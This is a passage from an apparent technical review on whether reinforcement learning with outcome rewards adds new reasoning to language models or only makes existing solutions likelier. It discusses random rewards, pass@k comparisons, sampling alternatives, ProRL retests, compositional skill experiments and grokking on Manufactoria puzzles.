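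This narrows the gap between rewards and text but doesn't explain why a few kilobytes of reward are enough. A large pretraining run contains more than 10¹⁴ bits. Even a tiny fraction of that is far more than any reward signal could supply, and it includes the language and mathematics that every attempt depends on. If this explains why so little reward is enough, reinforcement learning should be fast when the required change is small and should fail when nearly everything remains to be learned. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report this dependence in a simplified setting, where training succeeded only if the base model already gave the desired behaviour enough probability.

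### Gains without information about correctness

Researchers can test how much training depends on the information in rewards by replacing them with coin tosses. These random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, but training on them can still change the model. It reinforces whatever the model did in the attempts that happened to be rewarded, and the clipping rule, which limits how far an update can push a token's probability, may add a consistent bias. If the rule lets one update raise a probability by at most a fifth, a token at 0.01 can only reach 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1 without reaching the limit. One proposed explanation is that this favours behaviour that was already likely.

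The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts the best-known result, in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. On this model and test, nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards required no information about correctness. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

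Memorised test problems may explain part of this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on meaningless rewards makes Qwen retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees, reporting gains on models outside the Qwen family. It finds the clipping bias too small to explain these gains and points to the strength of the model instead, since a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. The paper's training questions don't appear in the listed sources of Qwen's training data, but that doesn't rule out memorised test problems.

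*Probe with Participation Trophies* avoids that difficulty by using newly generated arithmetic problems. The researchers took versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its training, and trained each for 500 updates. Neither correct nor random rewards helped the versions from early in pretraining. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% to an average of 82%, while random rewards raised it to only 6.8%. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, which is further next-token training on selected data, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% to an average of 40.3%, and four of the eight runs finished between 59% and 77.5%.

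Random rewards are an unreliable training method. Across twelve model versions from mid-training, their average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. But the successful runs show that a model can improve substantially even when the reward carries no information about which answers are right.

Two further experiments show that the model already had the skill, and that training on a prompt that called for mathematics was sometimes enough to bring it out. In the first, the researchers trained two neighbouring versions of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on identical attempts with identical random rewards. When the earlier version had written the attempts, the later version reached 80% in its best run, while the earlier version never finished above 9.5%. In the second, they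 replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. One of the 32 runs still climbed from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run got above 23%.

The same paper also gives evidence that the correctness of rewards can matter a great deal. The version from the end of pretraining gained about 75 points more from correct rewards than from random ones, so nearly all of its gain came from outcome information. Nobody could have predicted that gain from its starting score, because two OLMo-2 versions that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the same correct rewards.

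These results make the TinyLoRA scores harder to interpret, because Qwen2.5 is the model family in which random rewards worked best. Training the same 13 numbers with random rewards would show how much of the gain depended on rewarding correct answers. This is less of a concern for Thinking Machines' rank-1 result with Llama, because random rewards did little for Llama models.

Training on a single question is a similar test, because the rewards can carry no more information about the answer than the answer contains, which is less than 10 bits for a three-digit number. Morris and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang, Yang and colleagues in which a model learned from a single training example under certain settings. Any improvement on other questions would have to come from general habits that also help on the training question, such as working more carefully or finishing in the right format.

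### Knowledge that comes from computation

The evidence so far suggests that rewards mostly bring out what a model already has. The opposing argument is that counting bits leaves out what a model can work out for itself. If a mathematics question has exactly one answer, the question determines that answer. *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that the answer's Shannon entropy given the question is therefore zero, so someone with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from seeing it. A person or a language model may need hours of work to find the answer, and can learn a lot on the way.

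Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, as their main example. It learned without any human games, from the rules and a training algorithm, which both fit in a short program. After thousands of hours of computation, it played at a superhuman level, and its network's weights held megabytes of knowledge about openings and tactics. According to standard information theory, such a process can create almost no new information, because a fixed calculation can't add information to its inputs.

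They propose a measure called epiplexity, which takes the observer's limited computing power into account. Among all models that run within a time limit T, they look for the one that minimises

(bits needed to describe the model) + (average bits needed to describe the data with the model's help).

For the best model, the first term is the epiplexity, or learnable structure. The second is the part that still looks random to an observer with that much time.

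They tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. A language model had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. With rule 15, it quickly learned a simple pattern and then had nothing more to learn. With rule 30, it made no progress, because the result looked random. With rule 54, it kept improving and learned much more structure than with either of the other rules. An 8-bit rule can therefore give a model a lot to learn if the model doesn't have enough compute to run the rule exactly.

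The checker that assigns the reward can be a short rule, and the limit of one bit per episode restricts only how much an update reveals about that rule. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens, tries several approaches and finally finds one that works. The reward adds very little information, but the update makes the whole text more likely, including the approach that worked. After enough such updates, the model may use that approach immediately, having stored the result of a long computation that the bit count doesn't measure.

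AlphaZero shows that computation can produce knowledge on this scale, but its training signal was much richer than an outcome reward. At every move, it searched possible continuations, and it trained its network to imitate the choices the search favoured and to predict the winner. If each of 80 moves supplied even one useful bit, a game would provide 80 bits, against at most 1.6 for a win, draw or loss. A language model trained only on outcomes has no such target for each step. AlphaZero therefore supports the claim that short rules can lead to new knowledge, but it doesn't show that policy gradients on outcome rewards can find that knowledge with a practical amount of computation.

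### What a small update can prove about new reasoning

An update of 208 bits is too small to store a collection of newly discovered methods, so almost everything Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used to solve problems after TinyLoRA training must have come from the original model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already there and only the style had to change, for instance towards longer answers. Full training had a larger lead with the Math model, which could mean that some gains need more storage, although a small adapter may also be harder to train.

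A small update does not prove that the base model could already produce the same solutions at a practical rate. Singling out something that happens once in 8,192 attempts takes only 13 bits. Even a tiny update could therefore turn a method that never appeared in 8,192 samples into the model's usual approach, which would count as new reasoning under the definition used here. For example, the model might start combining two familiar steps that it had almost never used together.

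The size of an update, large or small, isn't enough to determine whether training elicited reasoning the base model already had or added new reasoning. Full training can alter billions of parameters even if the only visible result is that the model writes longer answers. Researchers therefore have to sample the base model many times and compare its solutions with those of the trained model.

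## Does training add solutions or make existing ones likelier?

The usual test of what a base model could already do is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For independent attempts with a pass rate of p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a pass rate of 0.001 on a problem looks unable to solve it if it gets only one attempt, but it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the pass rate to 0.5, the score at one attempt rises 500-fold. But pass@10,000, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts, hardly changes because it was already above 99.99%. So if the trained model's lead over the base model disappears as the number of attempts, k, grows, that suggests training made existing solutions likelier, which is called elicitation. If the trained model is still ahead at the largest k, it may be solving problems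 that the base model can't solve in that many attempts.

A benchmark score averages pass@k over many problems, and the curves for two models can cross as k increases. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time. If training raises one pass rate to 100% and lowers the other to zero, the average at one attempt rises from 5% to 50%, while the average at 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to 50%.

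### Where the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and trained models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and allowed 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The curves for programming and visual reasoning were similar. The programming result matters because a model can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by guessing.

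The trained models also solved few problems that their base models had not. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of about fifty coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not.

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning as currently practised doesn't produce new reasoning, and that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Their training runs support the first claim better than the second. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 held-out problems from the same collection and on MATH-500.

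| Updates | Held-back problems, pass@1 | Held-back problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 updates, the model had made most of its gain at one attempt, and its score at 256 attempts had barely changed. Another algorithm in the same comparison, Reinforce++, finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on both tests and on the training problems. The first model's clear loss came later, when 300 more updates raised its score at one attempt by about three points but lowered its score at 256 by more than four. By then, at 128 problems per update, it had gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times. Repeating a small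 set of problems may therefore have caused part of the narrowing.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's solutions were already among those the base model tends to write. They found that these solutions had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that it gave their tokens high probability on average. But a low average doesn't rule out a crucial step that the base model would almost never take. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one step to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, that step raises the perplexity by less than 1%. The measurement also covered only two problems, with 16 responses from each model.

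The comparison with distillation is more persuasive. Distillation trains a model on solutions that a stronger model has written, and here it lifted the whole pass@k curve well above the base model's. The test can therefore detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve, and it detected no such expansion from reinforcement learning.

### Similar gains without training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing solutions likelier, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve much the same. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method favours responses that are likely as a whole under the base model. It aims to draw a response x in proportion to p(x)^α, with α = 4, rather than with probability p(x) as in ordinary sampling.

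This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model can begin a solution with opening A or opening B. A leads to one complete response, with probability 0.4, and B leads to three, each with probability 0.2. Sharpening whole responses with α = 2 gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A is the more likely opening. Low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 at the first step, so B is more likely, even though each response that follows B is less likely than the one that follows A.

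Computing the exact probabilities would require summing over every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then repeatedly rewrites everything after a randomly chosen earlier point. The algorithm keeps or rejects each rewrite by comparing the base model's probabilities for the old and new versions. It tries ten rewrites before moving on to the next block and never uses a checker.

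| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one answer per problem | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, lowering the temperature alone gave two thirds of the gain from GRPO, and the full method gave 87%. Similarly, the full method gave 86% of the gain on the general Qwen2.5-7B model. The sampler's answers also stayed varied. With more than one attempt, it did better than GRPO on MATH-500, and with many attempts it matched the base model. Since the sampler uses no information about which answers are right, these gains can only come from what the base model already had.

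The results for a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, are weaker evidence because its GRPO training failed. The sampler beat GRPO by 60 points on HumanEval, but GRPO had lowered the model's score on that benchmark from 21.3% to 13.4% and had hardly improved its mathematics.

The main limitation is that the sampler has matched only the kind of reinforcement learning that leaves answers short. The GRPO model's answers averaged 671 tokens, far shorter than those of R1-Zero. The sampler also generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500, and by Karan and Du's formula this multiple grows in proportion to the length of the answer. With the same settings, a 10,000-token answer would need about 130 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Later work such as *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to guide this kind of sampling.

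### Longer training, and a second look at it

The best-known argument that training adds new reasoning comes from *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues. They suggested that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects, often only mathematics. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and, as in R1-Zero's training, regularly refreshed the reference copy, which helped the model keep exploring. The trained model did well on several kinds of puzzle that were very hard for the base model, including some on which the base model had failed even with the largest number of attempts tested.

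Wu and colleagues retested ProRL's models with far more attempts, up to 16,384 per puzzle. Four of ProRL's eight authors also took part in this second study. Many of the abilities that training seemed to have added were already in the base model, and training had made them likelier to appear. On a puzzle about dice, the base model solved nothing in four attempts but solved every problem within 8,192. The trained model solved 18% at the first attempt and all of them within 32. On a hard version of graph colouring, the base model solved 12% of problems at the first attempt and the trained model solved 96%, and both solved all of them within 2,048.

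Elicitation on this scale is very useful in practice, because a base model that succeeds once in several thousand attempts helps only someone who can recognise the right answer.

Part of the original gap may also have come from formatting. ProRL's training included this family of puzzles, so the trained model had learned the expected answer format. The base model often wrote correct answers in a form the checker rejected, such as a fraction in mathematical markup. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker accept more answer formats.

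Some differences remained after both changes. In boxnet, where the model has to output a structured plan, the trained model solved 49% of problems with 16,384 attempts, a level it had reached by 512 attempts, while the base model solved 35% with 16,384. On arc_1d, a puzzle about transforming rows of digits, the trained model solved 68% and the base model 57% with 2,048 attempts. Lucky guesses are unlikely on these tasks because the answers are long and structured. Under the definition used here, the extra boxnet solutions are good candidates for new reasoning at a budget of 16,384 attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to combine steps it could already carry out separately but rarely got right together. The base model was still slowly improving at the largest budget, so more attempts might narrow the gap.

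Wu and colleagues counted the questions across all their benchmarks that only one of the two models solved. The last two columns below show the relative size of those counts.

| Trained model | Solved only after training | Solved only before training | Share of base model's failures gained | Share of base model's successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, second version | 48 | 175 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
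| AceReason-7B | 28 | 56 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 26 | 86 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| AceReason-14B | 8 | 23 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 16 | 23 | 3.5% | 0.9% |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, which Wu and colleagues treat as the main result. However, the base models had solved at least three times as many questions as they had failed, so there were many more questions to lose than to gain. Four of the five models gained a larger share of the questions their base model had failed than they lost of those it had solved. Comparing shares is also biased, because many of the questions the base models solved are easy ones that no training would put at risk. The counts therefore show that total coverage fell, but they don't show that training finds almost nothing new when there is something to find.

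Some of this turnover is also chance. If a question's pass rate is one in 8,192, a set of 8,192 attempts has a 63% chance of containing at least one success. Two sets of attempts from the same model would then disagree on that question 46% of the time, and half of those disagreements would look like gains. Chance could easily produce Phi-4's split of 16 to 23, but not ProRL's split of 48 to 175, so the ProRL model did lose solutions.

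Chen, Yang and colleagues, who built the AceReason models, reported in 2025 that training improved pass@k at up to 1,024 attempts, most clearly on version 6 of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Wu and colleagues found no such advantage for the 7-billion-parameter model at 2,048 attempts. Of 131 questions, the model solved one only after training and two only before it.

These runs provide limited evidence about reinforcement learning in general because of the models they started from. ProRL, AceReason and Skywork all began from models that had already learned from R1's written solutions. Methods that R1 acquired through its own reinforcement learning would therefore count here as the base model's.

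### Why solutions get lost

A policy gradient doesn't have to reduce coverage. Wu and colleagues prove that if an update multiplied the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor, pass@k could not fall at any k. But in practice, training samples only a handful of attempts at each question and reinforces the correct ones among them.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the damage is concentrated on questions the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success, so the question rarely influences training. Meanwhile, updates from easier questions keep changing the same parameters, with nothing to protect the rare solution. The paper tests a simple remedy, which trains normally on questions with enough correct attempts and holds the model close to its original behaviour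 on the risky ones. In a study of 3,000 questions, ordinary GRPO lost rare solutions and the modified method kept them, with consistent results across random seeds. This suggests that the loss comes from how developers apply outcome rewards and that they can avoid much of it, but it does not show that training can find new solutions.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training and finds that some become solvable that the base model couldn't solve in 256 attempts. The model also stops solving other problems, and these losses increasingly cancel the gains as training continues. Overall pass@256 can therefore fall even while the model is learning to solve new problems, so the falling averages that Yue and colleagues report don't rule out new reasoning.

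The same paper then trained models on updates from only one kind of problem at a time, grouped by how many of eight attempts had succeeded. Updates from problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while updates from problems with more successes could lower it, sometimes by a lot. This supports the idea that practising what a model can already do narrows it. The evidence for new reasoning is less firm, because some problems would seem to become solvable if the unchanged base model were given another 256 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its base if the problems come in a suitable order.

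The lost variety is mostly in the final answers. Wu and colleagues drew 32 responses per question from several models and measured the entropy of the answers. On average, the answers from ProRL's starting model were about as spread out as 3.7 equally common ones, compared with 1.9 after training. The trained model was slightly less certain about each token, so its wording stayed varied even though its answers converged. When a question has one right answer, convergence on that answer is desirable, but extra attempts are of little use if the model converges on a wrong one.

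Making the trained model's sampling more random doesn't fully recover the lost solutions. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature until the trained model's entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's. Training had evidently made some of the missing solutions much less likely, and a general increase in randomness doesn't bring back a particular method.

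### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts, may explain some of the apparent losses in Wu and colleagues' study. On a puzzle about counting legs, the base model overtook the trained one by 40% to 30% at 1,024 attempts, and on a puzzle about family relationships by 100% to 88%. A model can easily hit on the right number of legs or the name of a relationship by varying its guesses. Guessing is less likely to explain a third reversal, on a task whose answers are precise numerical powers. The base model solved all of those problems within 32 attempts, while the trained model stopped at 90%.

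In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) count an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the usual name for written reasoning. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of that model trained with reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each attempt's reasoning several times.

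The base model caught up with the trained one when only final answers were graded, as Yue and colleagues had found for the same pair. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every number of attempts, when the reasoning also had to be correct. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model solved those problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. Training did not improve results on Minerva, perhaps because DAPO was trained only on mathematics with whole-number answers.

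The AIME results are among the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add solutions within a stated budget, but they depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that skips obvious steps may fail even if it has the right method. Wrongly accepting an attempt would help the base model, because one accepted attempt in 1,024 is enough to count a problem as solved. The gap remained under both lenient and strict rules for combining the judge's verdicts, so a few random errors probably don't explain it. A consistent bias toward the trained model's fuller writing style is harder to rule out.

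Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by hand and reached a different conclusion. On GSM8K, they read every correct-looking solution to the problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found that the base model had sound solutions for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. The checks were careful, but the AIME difference is a single problem. Yue and colleagues also used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on easier material than DAPO's. Reinforcement learning may well add little in that setting and more in Wen and colleagues'.

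Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding only the answer will, on average, favour sound reasoning, provided that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 20% of attempts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Attempts with correct reasoning then have an average advantage of 0.9 − 0.26 = +0.64, and those with flawed reasoning have 0.1 − 0.26 = −0.16. This explains how a model can learn to reason well without anyone checking its steps. But the advantage can strengthen only reasoning that appears in some of the attempts, so the proof describes elicitation and does not explain how a model would acquire a new method.

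### What counts as absent

A solution can be missing from a model's samples because of the sampling settings, even if the model gives it a reasonable probability. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If the model gives one token a probability of 99% and a better alternative 1%, the alternative is never drawn, however many attempts the model makes. The confidence limits on an unsolved question therefore apply to the model together with its sampling settings. Dropping these settings would not simply reveal more of the model's ability, because they also remove a lot of nonsense, and Yue and colleagues found that the base model did worse at temperatures above 1.

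The prompt also affects how well a base model scores. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, so that they and the trained models would get the same instructions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a newer base model, found that the quality and length of such examples can change a base model's scores substantially. For the hardest problems, its developers left the examples out because examples can restrict how long the model reasons, and measured pass@k over many attempts instead. They found that this also worked well for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, a base model with 120 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as the largest model in the comparisons above. It can solve difficult tasks without examples, though it rarely succeeds. The report doesn't compare these models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, but it shows that larger base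 models also produce rare correct solutions, which such training could make more common.

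## Experiments on skills the base model lacks

Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that appears in a model's attempts, but those attempts change as the model improves. Once a model masters a task it could barely do before, it may occasionally succeed at a slightly harder one, and practice on that task can make the next one possible. Each update only makes an existing behaviour more likely, but after enough updates the model may have a skill that the base model would almost never have shown.

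### Mastering one step at a time

Suppose a task takes five steps, and the model gets each one right one time in ten, independently of the others. It completes the task in 0.1⁵ of its attempts, or one in 100,000. With 16 attempts per group, only about one group in 6,250 contains a success. Now suppose the model first practises a task that needs only the first step, then one that needs the first two, and so on up to five. If it masters each task before moving on, it is likely to fail only at the newest step, so it needs about 10 attempts to get its first success on each task, or about 50 in all.

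Mastering each step takes more practice. If it takes 1,000 attempts per step, the total is 5,000, a twentieth of the average number needed for one success on the full task. Mastery doesn't have to be perfect. If the model still fails each learned step 10% of the time, the first successes on the five steps take about 10, 11, 12, 14 and 15 attempts, or 62 in all.

Graded tasks let the model learn the same amount in fewer attempts. A success on the full task carries −log₂(0.00001) ≈ 16.6 bits and takes 100,000 attempts. The first successes on the five graded tasks carry 3.3 bits each, which adds up to the same amount, but they take only 50 attempts in total.

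A skill built this way would usually count as new reasoning under the definition used here. At a pass rate of one in 100,000, the base model has only a 15% chance of solving the task at least once in 16,384 attempts, the largest budget in Wu and colleagues' comparisons. With ten such steps, the pass rate would be one in ten billion.

Real tasks may not meet the assumptions behind this arithmetic. The model must already take every step at a practical rate, because if it never takes the third step, it can't progress further, however well it has learned the first two. Someone must supply the intermediate tasks and a way to check each one, or collect a pool of tasks varied enough to happen to include them. The model must also be able to apply what it learned on one task to the next.

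### Combining known parts

To find out whether training can build a skill from parts, researchers need to know which parts the model had beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that transform a string, for example by removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to problems with a single function. The model saw the definitions only while generating those solutions, so afterwards it had to remember what each function did.

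The second stage used problems with hidden function definitions and right-or-wrong rewards. Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two sets, one for training and one for testing. They trained some models on single functions and others on nested pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)). They also trained a model on pairs using rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate its own correct solutions.

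| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | about 30% |

Training on problems that combine two functions also raised accuracy on problems that combine four from 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two. On problems with five functions, a model trained on both single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues saw the lead shrink with more attempts only on problems with one or two functions, which the starting model could often solve. Yue and colleagues had seen the same pattern on standard benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues argue that benchmarks full of problems the starting model can often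 solve make new skills hard to detect.

Reinforcement learning also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. On three-function problems, more than half of the starting model's failures ignored the nesting, and more than a third misread it. After training on pairs of functions, the model no longer ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was to get a single function wrong.

The first-stage fine-tuning complicates this result. Its roughly 116,000 solutions to single-function problems may have taught the model to stop after one function, a habit that reinforcement learning may then have partly undone. Llama had almost certainly seen nested function calls in ordinary code, so the idea of combining functions was probably not new to it. It did learn to carry out long combinations that it had failed to produce in 1,024 attempts.

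Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by pretraining a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar. Each rule of the grammar links a symbol to a longer string, so that b can expand into dff and dff can contract back into b. The pretraining text consisted of chains of these single steps. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to the one symbol it came from, and the reward depended only on the format and the final symbol.

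The model could write at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time, so it needed shortcuts that merge successive steps. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can replace bae with a directly. At the two hardest levels, which were absent from training, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 attempts each, so its average pass rate there was probably below one in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 updates and outnumbered single steps after about 12,500. The model kept reusing the shortcuts it had found, so its improvement didn't depend on finding them again by chance.

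Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off, as it also produced many invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain why GRPO filters these out. Suppose n of the G attempts in a group succeed, and a particular shortcut occurs in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. The push on the shortcut is then proportional to

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

If an invalid shortcut occurs in one of four successes and six of twelve failures, its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so GRPO makes it rarer. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the shortcut from the one success.

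The same paper extends the result to an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. After training, the model found valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. It also applied its shortcuts to new variables and to a pattern that training had never required.

### Whether practice on the parts is enough

The model that practised only single functions shows that training a model on separate skills doesn't always teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same for mathematics, where models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each but almost always failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks carries over to the individual skills better than the reverse,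 and recommends training on multi-step tasks rather than isolated skills.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, on six separate kinds of problem, such as those with a moving container or gravity. The model then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of these kinds, up from almost none. They suggest that skills combine more easily in programming than in mathematics because a programmer can merge two working modules, while a mathematics problem that needs two skills may also need a new plan.

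How a task's steps fit together also affects its difficulty. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deep, lopsided ones. Expressions with most of their depth on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), stayed fragile. A developer who ranks tasks only by their number of steps may therefore put them in the wrong order.

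In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) reach a conclusion less favourable to reinforcement learning. They tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on program synthesis, in which the model has to find a program that does what the task requires. A few supervised examples were enough to teach the models to combine operations, provided that the examples left no simpler way to get the answer. Reinforcement learning maintained this ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations.

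That conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding that practice on pairs of functions helped with problems that combine five. One possible reason is that their problems state which functions to apply and in what order, so a model that has learned to work through two can use the same procedure for five. In program synthesis, the model must also choose the functions. With 50 to choose from, there are 2,500 ordered pairs and 125,000 ordered triples, so each function added to the sequence makes a lucky first success much rarer.

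### When every attempt fails

GRPO has nothing to compare when every attempt fails. Sun and colleagues studied this case with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text language for the solutions, so no model could have seen answers in that form. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a tape only if it contains a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. For a single puzzle, 128 failures are compatible with a pass rate of up to 2.3%, but if all 100 test puzzles received 128 attempts, the average pass rate was probably below 0.023%.

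Sun and colleagues found that the model learned nothing from ordinary GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. They then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This reward rose for about 100 updates and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. They went back to right-or-wrong rewards, starting from this partly trained model. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, then rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole family of problems. They call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after long apparent stagnation.

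The model still received some reward during the flat period. Each update used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, so 450 updates involved about 345,600 attempts. Even a pass rate of 0.01% would have produced about 35 successes. The pass rate can also rise suddenly without a sudden discovery, as it does in the five-step task if all five steps improve together.

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
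|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The model makes most of its progress on individual steps while its score on the whole task is still near zero. A developer who judged the run by that score after 300 updates would have stopped it too early.

Sun and colleagues tried to make the jump in score come earlier. Saving successful solutions and reusing them when the same puzzle came up again did this, but the model then took longer to reach a high score. Showing the model the test cases it had failed and letting it continue also brought the jump forward, but made training somewhat less stable.

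They also replaced partial credit with a sequence of easier puzzles, and success depended on which puzzles they chose. After training on some basic families, one model practised recognising patterns of colours, and another practised reading the colours as binary numbers. These two intermediate families were about equally hard, but the first model went on to master the target family almost completely, while the second made little progress. Pattern recognition shares component skills with the target family, unlike binary arithmetic. So in the five-step example, an intermediate task has to exercise the steps that the next task needs, as well as being easier.

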